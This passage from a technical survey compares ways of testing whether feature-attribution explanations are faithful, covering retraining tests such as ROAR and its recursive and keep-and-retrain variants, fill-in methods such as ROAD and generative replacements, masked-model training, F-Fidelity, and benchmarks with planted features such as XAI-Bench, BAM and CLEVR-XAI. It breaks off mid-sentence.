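As with the decoy patch, retraining on ordinary data can keep the test from showing that an explanation is faithful. If two features carry the same information and the model uses only one, a retrained model can use the other and lose no accuracy when the first is removed. Hooker and colleagues answer that researchers should test many removal fractions and look for the sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed. They also concede that ROAR is unsuitable for models that ignore some features, such as a simple rule that uses one of two equivalent fields. Testing those models would require recomputing the attributions after every retraining. This was infeasible at the scale of their experiments, and they judged it unnecessary for deep networks.

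Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, recomputed the attributions after each retraining, for text. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Ordinary ROAR masks "great" first and then the word ranked next in the original model's attributions, perhaps "movie". A retrained model can still tell from "liked" that the review is positive. In recursive ROAR, the researcher masks the top-ranked tenth of the words, retrains, computes new attributions from the retrained model, and uses them to choose the next tenth to mask. Once "great" is masked, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method ranks "liked" first and the next step masks it.

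Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as removal in the correct order on the 16-feature artificial data, with a linear model's weights as the attribution, while ordinary ROAR did worse. Madsen and colleagues then tested four attribution methods on eight language datasets and two types of model. No method was consistently the most faithful. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the gradient and rarely did enough better to justify it. On a dataset of long medical records about diabetes, the gradient beat random masking only when the test was recursive.

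To compare results across papers, they reduce each curve to a single score. The score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the largest possible area, which a method would reach if accuracy dropped immediately to the level it has when every word is masked. Suppose random masking gives accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 over three equal steps, a method gives 80, 65 and 60, and full masking gives 50. The gaps between random masking and the method add up to 35, and the largest possible gaps add up to 90, so the score is 35/90, or about 0.39.

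Madsen and colleagues believe that recursion makes a poor result informative. Under ordinary ROAR, a curve no lower than random could mean an unfaithful method or redundant data; under recursive ROAR, they count the method as unfaithful. That conclusion applies to methods, not individual explanations, because after the first step the attributions describe new models. With the decoy digits, a good method would highlight the patch for the first model and the digit for the second, and both would improve its score under recursive ROAR. This is a sensible way to choose a method, but it does little to show whether a particular heat map is accurate.

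The computation needed for retraining also limits which methods and models anyone can test. Removing one word at a time would detect redundancy best, but each step needs a new round of training. Madsen and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they tried single-word steps, although the curves changed. They consider the test impractical for attribution methods whose computation grows exponentially with the number of features, and difficult for large language models.

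### When the mask reveals the class

A retrained model can also learn from the position of the removed pixels. Suppose the images belong to two equally common classes, and the object that identifies the class is always on the left in class A and always on the right in class B. A correct attribution highlights the object, so removal turns the left half of every A image and the right half of every B image grey. If the remaining half shows the same sort of background in both classes, guessing the class from that background would be right only 50% of the time. But after training on thousands of these images, the new model learns that grey on the left means A, and its accuracy is 100%. ROAR therefore measures no drop in accuracy and gives a correct attribution the worst possible result.

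Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this as an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask (the record of which pixels were removed) and x′ the altered image, and let I stand for the information that one quantity carries about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. On the right, the first term is the class information in the surviving pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image. In the two-class example, the values in bits are 1 = 0 + 1 − 0. The last term is zero because anyone can see which pixels are grey. If nobody could locate the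 filled pixels, the sum would be 0 = 0 + 1 − 1, and accuracy would fall to 50%, as it should.

Rong and colleagues found that the leak is large in practice. They trained a classifier to label images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks and no pixel values. With masks made from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to detect which pixels had been replaced with the average colour, and it made almost no mistakes. A retrained classifier can therefore detect the mask and use it to predict the class.

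This may explain part of the worst result in the ROAR experiments. A random mask contains no information about the class, so every attribution method starts at a disadvantage against it. The leak also makes the benchmark inconsistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant first, and retrained the model each time. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. Their test, ROAD, fills in the missing pixels so that the mask is hard to detect.

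### Smooth maps score better

One NeurIPS referee had suspected that ROAR might favour coarse heat maps over fine-grained ones. Song and colleagues tested this by taking heat maps from several attribution methods and applying a filter that smooths each map or spreads its highest values to neighbouring pixels. The filter uses neither the image nor the model, so it cannot add information about how the model works. On CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (a dataset of house numbers), the filtered maps generally got better ROAR results than the originals. ROAD showed the same tendency. The exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already so coarse that the filter hardly changes them.

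Smoothness also predicted how the methods differed in retrained accuracy. Song and colleagues measured the roughness of each unfiltered map by its total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In linear fits across the methods, roughness accounted for 83% to 96% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed. The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which remove whole objects, is consistent with this result.

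The blurring result is weaker evidence against ROAR than Song and colleagues suggest. Blurring adds no information about the model, but a blurred heat map might still be more accurate than a noisy one, just as smoothing a grainy photograph can bring it closer to the real scene. This explanation does not work for the random rectangle, which contained no signal to recover. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the ROAR scores, rather than giving up ROAR, so that readers can judge how much of a method's lead smoothness might explain.

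### Negative attributions and keep-and-retrain

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the worse-than-random results on three image collections and traced them to negative attributions. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score down, so pixels with large negative scores are removed last, though they are often relevant. The upright stroke of a handwritten 7 also looks like a 1, so an attribution for the answer "7" may give it a negative score. In an image of a 1, the same stroke gets a positive score. ROAR then deletes the stroke from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s, and a retrained model can learn that an upright stroke means 7. Cai and colleagues prove, with some approximation, that evidence shared between classes becomes more informative after such a removal. As in the left-and-right example, this happens because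 the pixels removed depend on the class.

Hooker and colleagues' own data contain some evidence of this. When they squared the basic methods' scores, so that only size counted, the methods did slightly better than random. The sign of the scores therefore explains why the basic methods fell behind random, but it hardly explains why VarGrad beat random by more than 50 points on ImageNet.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest. Hooker and colleagues had also tried this, as KAR (Keep And Retrain), where higher accuracy is better, but dismissed it because the attribution methods all scored within a narrow range. In their results, however, the ranking of methods also reversed. When a tenth of each ImageNet image was kept, accuracy was 70.38% with the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients, 63.60% with random pixels, and only 53.38% with those ranked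 highest by VarGrad, which had done best under ROAR. Keeping the tenth that integrated gradients ranked lowest, which is what remains after the top 90% is removed, gave 68.20%. Both the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels under integrated gradients were therefore more useful to a new model than random pixels, as one would expect if pixels with strongly negative attributions matter or the mask leaks information.

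Cai and colleagues found the same pattern. The table gives retrained accuracy (%) when a tenth of each image remains.

| Dataset and pixels kept | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, lowest-ranked (ROAR) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST digits, highest-ranked (KAR) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, lowest-ranked (ROAR) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
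| CIFAR-10, highest-ranked (KAR) | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 photographs, lowest-ranked (ROAR) | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10 photographs, highest-ranked (KAR) | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Integrated gradients comes first in every KAR row, and Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the test works, because theory predicts that integrated gradients should win. They are assuming the quality of the method that the benchmark is meant to assess. They also apply this reasoning inconsistently. When integrated gradients did about as badly as a random ranking on a Swin transformer, a newer type of image classifier, they blamed the attribution method rather than the test. They have some independent evidence for that explanation, because the heat maps highlight uninformative regions of the image.

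The mask can also leak the class when the researcher keeps pixels instead of removing them. If the researcher keeps the left half of every A image and the right half of every B image, the new model can predict the class from the position of the grey area. This leak makes the attribution look better, whereas under ROAR it would make the attribution look worse.

Cai and colleagues also propose a faster test that stays closer to the original model. It freezes the explained network and retrains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal summary of an image into a class. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and it leaves most of the original model unchanged. But the frozen layers again receive images unlike any in their training. With a random tenth of the pixels kept on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.1%, compared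 with 63.3% after full retraining, so the test brings back much of the distribution shift.

### Retraining tests in 2026

Researchers still use the original ROAR to support new attribution methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a variant of integrated gradients and reports that it lowered retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than any competing method, to about 30% with half the pixels removed. The paper concludes that the method best identifies the features behind the model's decisions. Low retrained accuracy cannot establish that by itself, because removing a random rectangle can also lower retrained accuracy.

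*AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies ROAR to tables, including the Adult Income dataset, which has 104 columns. It averages the attributions across the training data to get one ranking of the columns, then replaces the top columns with their averages in every row and retrains. Because every row loses the same columns, the mask cannot reveal anyone's class. But this tests a global ranking, and a method could do well on it while explaining individual predictions badly. Redundancy also remains, partly because the table has a separate column for each possible answer to a categorical question. If the test removes the column for "married", a retrained model can still infer that someone is married when all the other marital-status columns are zero.

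## The view that removal should produce inputs the model can handle

Retraining adapts a model to the altered inputs, but the result is no longer the model that the explanation describes. Some researchers therefore keep the explained model and try to make the altered inputs resemble its training data more closely. When the bank removes income from an application, it could fill in a plausible income instead of zero. It could also train its model from the start on applications with missing fields. A compromise is to fine-tune a copy of the bank's model for the test and leave the original unchanged.

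### Filling in pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD, short for RemOve And Debias, to test a trained image classifier without changing it. ROAR paints every removed pixel the average colour. ROAD estimates it from the eight pixels around it:

removed pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

The direct neighbours are closer, so they get twice the weight of the diagonal ones, and the eight weights add up to 1. If a neighbour is missing too, its value becomes another unknown in the equation, and the computer solves all the equations together.

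Suppose an image brightens steadily from left to right, so that every row has the values 40, 60, 80, 100. If the test removes the 60 and the 80 from one row, the equations for the missing pixels a and b are a = 46.67 + b/6 and b = 70 + a/6. The solution is a = 60 and b = 80, the same as the removed values.

ROAD then adds a little random noise to the filled-in pixels. Without it, each of these pixels would be an exact weighted average of its neighbours, and a network could learn to detect that pattern and recover the mask, which may reveal the class.

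Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the two orders gave unrelated rankings. With the new fill-in, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 after retraining and 0.58 without it. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 for most relevant first and 0.94 for least relevant first, against 0.15 and 0.09 with the average colour). Rong and colleagues concluded that researchers can skip the retraining, which reduced the time to evaluate one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

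The results were weaker on Food-101, which has larger photographs. Retraining still made little difference to the rankings, but without retraining, the rankings from the two removal orders had a correlation of −0.03, worse than the 0.32 with the average colour. Rong and colleagues note that the attribution methods scored so similarly that small differences could change their ranking.

Rankings can also agree while distribution shift remains. With half the pixels removed from CIFAR-10 images, in the order given by a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the original classifier labelled 45.6% of the filled-in images correctly, while a classifier retrained on such images labelled 67.5% correctly. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) chose ROAD to assess explanations of traffic-sign classifiers partly on the grounds that it avoids distribution shift, but these figures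 suggest that ROAD only reduces it.

### Generated fill-ins

A generative model can produce more natural replacements. Rong and colleagues tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to fill gaps so that a second network can't pick out the invented pixels. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the original CIFAR-10 classifier, which was 84.5% on clean images. Within each row, the removed pixels are the same and only the fill-in differs.

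| Pixels removed | Average colour | Neighbours (ROAD) | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.1 | 67.7 | 74.5 |
| 50% | 14.7 | 45.6 | 66.6 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 24.6 | 25.5 |

Removing the top tenth of the pixels lowers the classifier's accuracy by 40, 17 or 10 percentage points, depending on what replaces them, so an accuracy drop reported without the replacement value means very little.

The GAN's images looked the most natural, and its fill-ins were the hardest to detect, but they did not make the rankings more consistent. Without retraining, the correlation between the two removal orders was −0.07 for the GAN and 0.58 for ROAD. The GAN also added new features, such as markings on a dog's coat, and produced visible artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. It also needs training and tuning, so Rong and colleagues recommend the simpler fill-in.

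### Replacements chosen to change the output

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, object to deletion for a different reason. Suppose two reviews are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad". The model classifies the first as positive and the second as negative, and an explanation correctly highlights the last word of each. Deleting that word leaves the same text in both cases. If the model classifies this text as positive, the deletion changes the output for the second review but not the first, so the test rejects the first review's explanation even though it is correct.

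Their alternative is to change the highlighted feature to another value and see whether the output changes. For features with a list of possible values, the program tries other values until the prediction switches. If a model predicts that someone aged 10–16 is a student, and the explanation highlights the age group, the program might try 35–48. For text, it searches for a small change to the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) that lowers the probability of the original class.

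The score is the share of inputs whose prediction switched, divided by the average distance between the original and altered inputs. If one method's explanations switch 80% of predictions at an average distance of 2, the score is 0.4. Another method that switches 60% at an average distance of 1 scores 0.6 and ranks higher. Ge and colleagues used the explanations of a logistic regression as ground truth, because anyone can read its weights. They report that their score correlated with this ground truth better than the deletion measures did.

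The model being explained is again the original one, but the altered inputs may not resemble its training data. Changing a schoolchild's age to 40 while leaving the other fields alone produces an unlikely record, and an optimised embedding may not correspond to any word. A program that searches for a change that switches the decision may also find an input on which the model behaves oddly. The method also does not handle redundancy. At the bank that accepts either a salary or a guarantor, changing only the salary will not switch the decision for an applicant who has both.

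### Training the model on masked inputs

The second approach makes masked inputs familiar to the model. Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in 2021 that a model's response to unfamiliar input depends partly on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. They trained language models to handle masked inputs, but only with a fixed number of words masked.

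Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this to any number. Andreas Madsen had also led the work on recursive ROAR, and the new method keeps its procedure but drops the retraining. They use RoBERTa, a language model whose original training consists of guessing masked words. That training hides only about 15% of the words, whereas a removal test hides anything from none to all, and fine-tuning for a task may make the model forget what a mask means. Their method has three steps:

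1. Fine-tune the model on the task with half of each training batch intact. In every text of the other half, choose a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words.
2. Check that the masked test inputs look familiar to the model, by comparing its internal activations on them with its activations on randomly masked validation texts.
3. Mask the words a tenth at a time, as in recursive ROAR. The attribution method is faithful if performance falls below the level that random masking gives.

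The second step matters because random masking rarely hides the same words as masking guided by an explanation. There are about 17 trillion ways to mask 10 words out of 100, and masking guided by an explanation of a film review will hide the words of praise. The check is a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the inputs are familiar. It can show that they are unfamiliar, but, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, passing the test doesn't prove that they are familiar.

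They applied the method to 16 classification datasets and nine attribution methods. Attributions that work by masking words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. This makes sense because the masked inputs used to compute those attributions are now also familiar to the model. The test also takes little enough computation that a search program can look for the masking order that scores best. Such an order is open to the circularity objection, though the search has less odd behaviour to exploit because the model is familiar with masks.

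Unlike in ROAR and recursive ROAR, the model being explained is the one that developers deploy. But the method only works if that model was trained with masking, so it can't help a regulator who receives an ordinary classifier. Masked training may also change which features the model uses. An ordinary model might ignore monthly salary when it has the annual figure, but a model trained on many applications without the annual figure is more likely to learn to use the monthly one. Explanations of the second model may be perfectly faithful to it, but they tell us little about the ordinary model.

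### Fine-tuning a copy for the test

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) leave the deployed model unchanged and fine-tune a copy on inputs with random parts masked. They use the same copy to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each. Because the training masks are random, they can't reveal the class.

During fine-tuning, at most a fraction β of each input is masked, and the test stays within the same limit. Let N be the number of elements in the input and s the number that the explanation marks as important. The test removes a random sample of those s elements, of size

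min(α·s, β·N)

where α is the share that the researcher would like to remove. The score is the copy's accuracy on intact inputs minus its accuracy after removal, averaged over random samples. A second score removes elements from outside the explanation, where a smaller drop is better.

With N = 1,000, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an explanation of 100 pixels loses 50 of them. An explanation of 400 pixels would lose 200, but the limit reduces this to 100. Suppose exactly 100 pixels matter and the attribution ranks them first. Marking the top 100 removes 50 important pixels. Marking the top 200 removes 100 pixels, of which about 50 are important, and marking the top 400 also removes 100, of which about 25 are important. The score therefore rises until s reaches 100, stays level until 200 and then falls. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this result under idealised assumptions and use it to estimate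 how many features an explanation should contain.

To compare removal tests, they took heat maps from a standard attribution method and replaced growing proportions with noise, from 0% to 100%. A good test should rank the maps from least to most noisy. The table gives the correlation between that order and each test's ranking when the test removes the important pixels, with signs set so that 1 is perfect. R-Fidelity, an earlier test, also removes a random sample of the important elements, but it uses the original model and has no overall limit.

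| Heat maps and dataset | Original model, full removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR almost exactly reversed the order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. F-Fidelity did best overall, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four rows without fine-tuning, so much of the improvement probably comes from removing fewer pixels at a time. On two text datasets, R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity both recovered the order almost perfectly.

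The experiment assumes that adding noise to a heat map makes it worse, which is reasonable if the map was good to begin with. It does not show that F-Fidelity can choose between two plausible maps that differ less obviously. The explanation also describes the original model, while the score comes from the copy. The copy starts from the original's weights, so it is presumably more similar to the original than ROAR's retrained models are, but it may have learned to handle missing pixels by relying on different pixels than the original does.

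### How far results depend on the replacement value

Researchers who leave the model unchanged must still choose what to put in place of a removed feature. To measure how much this choice matters, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion and insertion tests with 11 replacement values, including noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept only part of the original's frequencies. For deletion, they compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50 classifier. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement value for both this classifier and a vision transformer.

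Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading. They measured how unfamiliar an image was by the distance between the classifier's internal representation of it and the nearest one from the training data. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in training, while most of the deletion score came from more familiar images. They suspect that the insertion score mainly reflects how quickly an attribution makes the image recognisable again, whatever the starting image.

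Even for a linear model, the best ranking of features can depend on the replacement values. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), replacing x₁ with zero lowers the output by 3 and replacing x₂ with zero lowers it by 5, so the best ranking puts x₂ first. If the test instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, the average change is 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so a ranking by size of change puts x₁ first. Picard and colleagues prove that integrated gradients and occlusion are among the optimal methods for a linear model under zero replacement, while the plain gradient is optimal under uniform noise.

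They treat this as a contradiction in the metrics, but for the linear model both rankings are correct answers to different questions, one about total change and the other about rate of change. The mistake would be to report either one as the only faithfulness ranking. Deep networks are harder to interpret because a researcher can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the different questions and how much from the network's reaction to a strange image.

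Picard and colleagues report that Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) had also found that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement value. Blücher and colleagues proposed a combined measure, SRG, to make the results consistent. When Picard and colleagues tried it with more attribution methods and more replacement values, some of the inconsistency returned.

Picard and colleagues also found that the replacements that removed the most information, judged by how far they lowered the classifier's raw outputs, produced the least familiar images. Most replacements were not neutral either, since the classifier confidently named a class when shown an image made only of the replacement. They instead search for an image that brings the activations feeding the classifier's last layer as close to zero as possible, which leaves the classifier with almost no evidence for any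 class. This image differs for each classifier. Pasting parts of it over a photograph gave a better trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar than the standard replacements did.

### Equalising how much text remains

Comparisons between attribution methods can also go wrong because the test removes more for one method than for another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a pair of scores that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 for language models that generate text one word at a time. The scores remove words individually at random, rather than deleting whole sets. They keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise set its embedding to zero. The sufficiency score measures how much of the original output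 survives. The comprehensiveness score reverses the probabilities, so that important words are usually removed, and measures how much the output changes.

If an attribution method gives high scores to everything, the sufficiency test keeps more words, and that alone makes the model's output change less. On IMDb film reviews, with a Llama model, random attributions kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random attributions got the better sufficiency score, 0.132 against 0.089.

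Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal a target π. Suppose one method scores four words 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, and another scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.2 words on average and the second keeps 2. For a target of π = 0.5, raising the first method's scores to the power 1/2 makes them identical to the second's. The test then repeats the comparison for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

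Huang and Chan applied the corrected scores to a Llama and a Mistral model on five datasets. Random attributions now had the lowest average sufficiency on both models. But on comprehensiveness, they beat three of the real methods, including attention, on one model and the plain gradient on the other. The real methods generally beat random only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the attributions put the most important words in the wrong order.

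Grad-ELLM, an attribution method that Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, had the best average comprehensiveness. The test uses the original model, but they acknowledge that zeroed embeddings are still unlike natural text. The correction equalises the expected number of words, but five adjectives may carry far more information than five articles.

### When the fill-in restores what was removed

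Suppose a bank's model reads only annual salary. If the bank removed that field and estimated it from monthly salary, the estimate would be exactly right and the score would not change, so the only field the model uses would appear unimportant. The bank could instead copy the annual salary of a random other applicant. That would remove the information, but it might pair an annual salary of 20,000 with a monthly salary of 5,000, which no real applicant has. The mismatch would not affect this model, which ignores monthly salary, but the output of a model that used both fields would be hard to interpret.

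The same thing happens in images. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow. When that snow is removed, a generative model uses the remaining snow to fill the gap with more snow, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation appears wrong. If an incorrect explanation highlights the dog, the generative model replaces the dog with snow, which adds to the evidence for "husky". Picard and colleagues therefore want replacements that don't depend on the image, and accept that these will look less natural.

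ROAD has a milder form of the problem. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so ROAD can restore scattered pixels fairly well, but not the inside of a large block. This may be one reason ROAD, like ROAR, favours smooth heat maps.

Masked training has the same problem, because the model can learn to infer the missing value from other inputs. If it was trained on many applications with a monthly salary but no annual one, masking the annual figure may barely change its output. This correctly shows what the model can do without the annual figure, but not whether the model used the figure when it was present.

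A researcher who knows which features overlap can remove them together. Removing both salary fields leaves only weaker clues to salary, such as occupation, so a salary drawn from people in the same occupation is a fair replacement. The test then measures the importance of salary as a whole but cannot divide it between the two fields.

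## The view that explanations should be tested on planted features

Removal tests often rank attribution methods differently, and on natural data nobody knows which ranking is right. Some researchers therefore want to check explanations, and the tests used to evaluate them, on planted features. An experimenter puts these features into the data or the model to know at least part of the correct answer.

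*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer centre that stamps a small watermark on its X-rays and a general hospital that doesn't. The centre sees more cancer, so a model may learn to rely on the watermark. A developer who already suspects this can compare the model's outputs with and without it. But developers mostly use heat maps to find artefacts they don't suspect, and then they have nothing to check the map against. Zhou and colleagues accept that researchers have to use proxies on natural data, but they recommend calibrating each new proxy against ground truth first.

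*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) did something similar for its own faithfulness measures, called trend tests. It trained a model with a known spurious correlation, and the trend tests scored a smoothed, squared version of integrated gradients higher than the plain one. A separate debugging test on the same model gave the same ranking.

### Data with a known rule

The most controlled approach is to generate all the data. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, introduced XAI-Bench, a library of artificial tables. The researcher chooses the features' distribution and correlations, and the rule that produces the labels, then trains an ordinary model on the result. Because the distribution is known, the researcher can calculate exactly the model's average output when only some of the features are known,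 and no other information is needed to compute Shapley values.

Suppose two features each have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the model is f = x₁. At the input (1, 1), the expected value of x₁ given only x₂ is 0.5. The average outputs are therefore 0 with no features known, 1 with x₁, 0.5 with x₂ and 1 with both, which gives Shapley values of 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. With real data, the researcher would have to estimate the 0.5, and with many features there are too many such quantities to estimate well.

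The table compares each method's correlation with the exact Shapley values against its results on two proxies. The first dataset has a nonlinear rule and a correlation of 0.5 between features, and its model is a small neural network. The second imitates a real dataset of wine measurements, and its model is a decision tree. A higher ROAR score is better here.

| Attribution method | Exact Shapley, first dataset | Infidelity (lower is better) | ROAR | Exact Shapley, wine | ROAR, wine |
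|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.036 | 0.465 | 0.945 | 0.549 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.050 | 0.455 | 0.825 | 0.780 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.053 | 0.432 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.019 | 0.432 | 0.685 | 0.818 |
| Random | 0.004 | 0.114 | 0.380 | 0.004 | 0.698 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.025 | 0.365 | −0.108 | 0.664 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.126 | 0.329 | −0.064 | 0.625 |

SHAP approximates Shapley values by assuming that features are independent, while SHAPR allows for dependence. On the first dataset, ROAR ranked the methods in the same order as the exact values did, apart from a tie, but the gaps between adjacent methods were smaller than the variation between trials. On the wine data, ROAR ranked SHAPR last, well below random scores, even though SHAPR was closest to the exact values. Infidelity ranked L2X second on the first dataset, although L2X's scores had no correlation with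 the exact values.

This kind of Shapley value is only one possible reference, so these results don't prove that the proxies are wrong. It gives credit to x₂ even though the model doesn't use it, just as it gave credit to the monthly salary field. Liu and colleagues also provide the kind that describes only the model, and recommend it for explaining why a model refused a loan.

### Objects in photographs and rendered scenes

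For images, an experimenter can plant an object instead of a rule. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each kind of object appears in 1,000 images of each kind of scene. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Their benchmark, BAM, assumes only that a pasted dog matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, without assuming its exact importance to either.

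They checked this assumption by removing the objects and the scenes in turn. Without the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene classifier's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. Because this check is itself a fixed-model removal test, the drops in accuracy could partly reflect how unusual the altered images are. But the scene classifier's high accuracy without objects is strong evidence that it doesn't need them.

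BAM then asks three things of an attribution method:

- Object pixels should score higher for the object classifier than for the scene classifier.
- For the scene classifier, a pasted object should score lower than the piece of scene it covers.
- If a dog-shaped patch has been adjusted until it barely changes the model's output, adding it should barely change the attribution.

Grad-CAM did well on all three tests. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both classifiers, and the dog's edges were always visible. On the third test, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the harmless patch much more attribution in over 80% of the images.

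Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) use computer-rendered scenes in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Each of the 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, and a network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that writes each question can also mark the pixels of the object in question, without a human annotator. Different questions about the same image depend on different objects, so an explanation method cannot succeed by outlining whatever is in the picture.

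The main score is the share of attribution that lies on the relevant pixels. The table gives the average share for single-object questions that the network answered correctly.

| Attribution method | On the target object | On the target object, large targets only | On any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
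| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Integrated gradients almost always found the objects but was worse than LRP at choosing between them. Arras and colleagues picked each method's settings on the same benchmark they report, which somewhat inflates every method's score. Integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71 with a black image as the baseline, which is what its inventors used. Samek also co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP.

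Grad-CAM was among the best methods on BAM and the worst on CLEVR-XAI, while guided backpropagation did badly on BAM and fairly well on CLEVR-XAI. Results can therefore differ between benchmarks even when both have known answers. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM produces a coarse map, and BAM's objects take up between a third and a half of the scene, whereas many of CLEVR-XAI's rendered shapes are small. When Arras and colleagues kept only large targets, the overlap between Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels and the target rose from 0.17 to 0.55. The benchmarks also use different criteria. BAM mostly tests whether a map changes when the model or input changes, while CLEVR-XAI tests whether it highlights the right place.

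The rendered scenes don't provide a perfect ground truth either. A network could identify a shape from its shadow, which the marked pixels leave out. For complex questions, which may compare or count several objects, Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they made three alternative masks. To check their assumption that the network relies on the target object, they restricted the test to questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The scores hardly changed, which is reassuring, although this check uses heat maps to validate the ground truth that is meant to evaluate them.

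### When the model ignores the planted feature

An experimenter who plants a feature knows that it predicts the label, but not that the model uses it. The cancer model might rely on the watermark, or it might learn to recognise tumours as doctors do. In the second case, a faithful explanation would assign the watermark little importance, and the benchmark would count that explanation as wrong.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo (2020) planted a spurious background bug. According to Zhou and colleagues, the dataset paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly predicted the animal, and the test counted an attribution as correct only if it highlighted the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on this dataset could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone, or both, so a correct attribution would not necessarily highlight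 the background. They also point out that cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, so even the background by itself may reveal the animal.

Their remedy is to make every other feature useless. The procedure for two classes has three steps:

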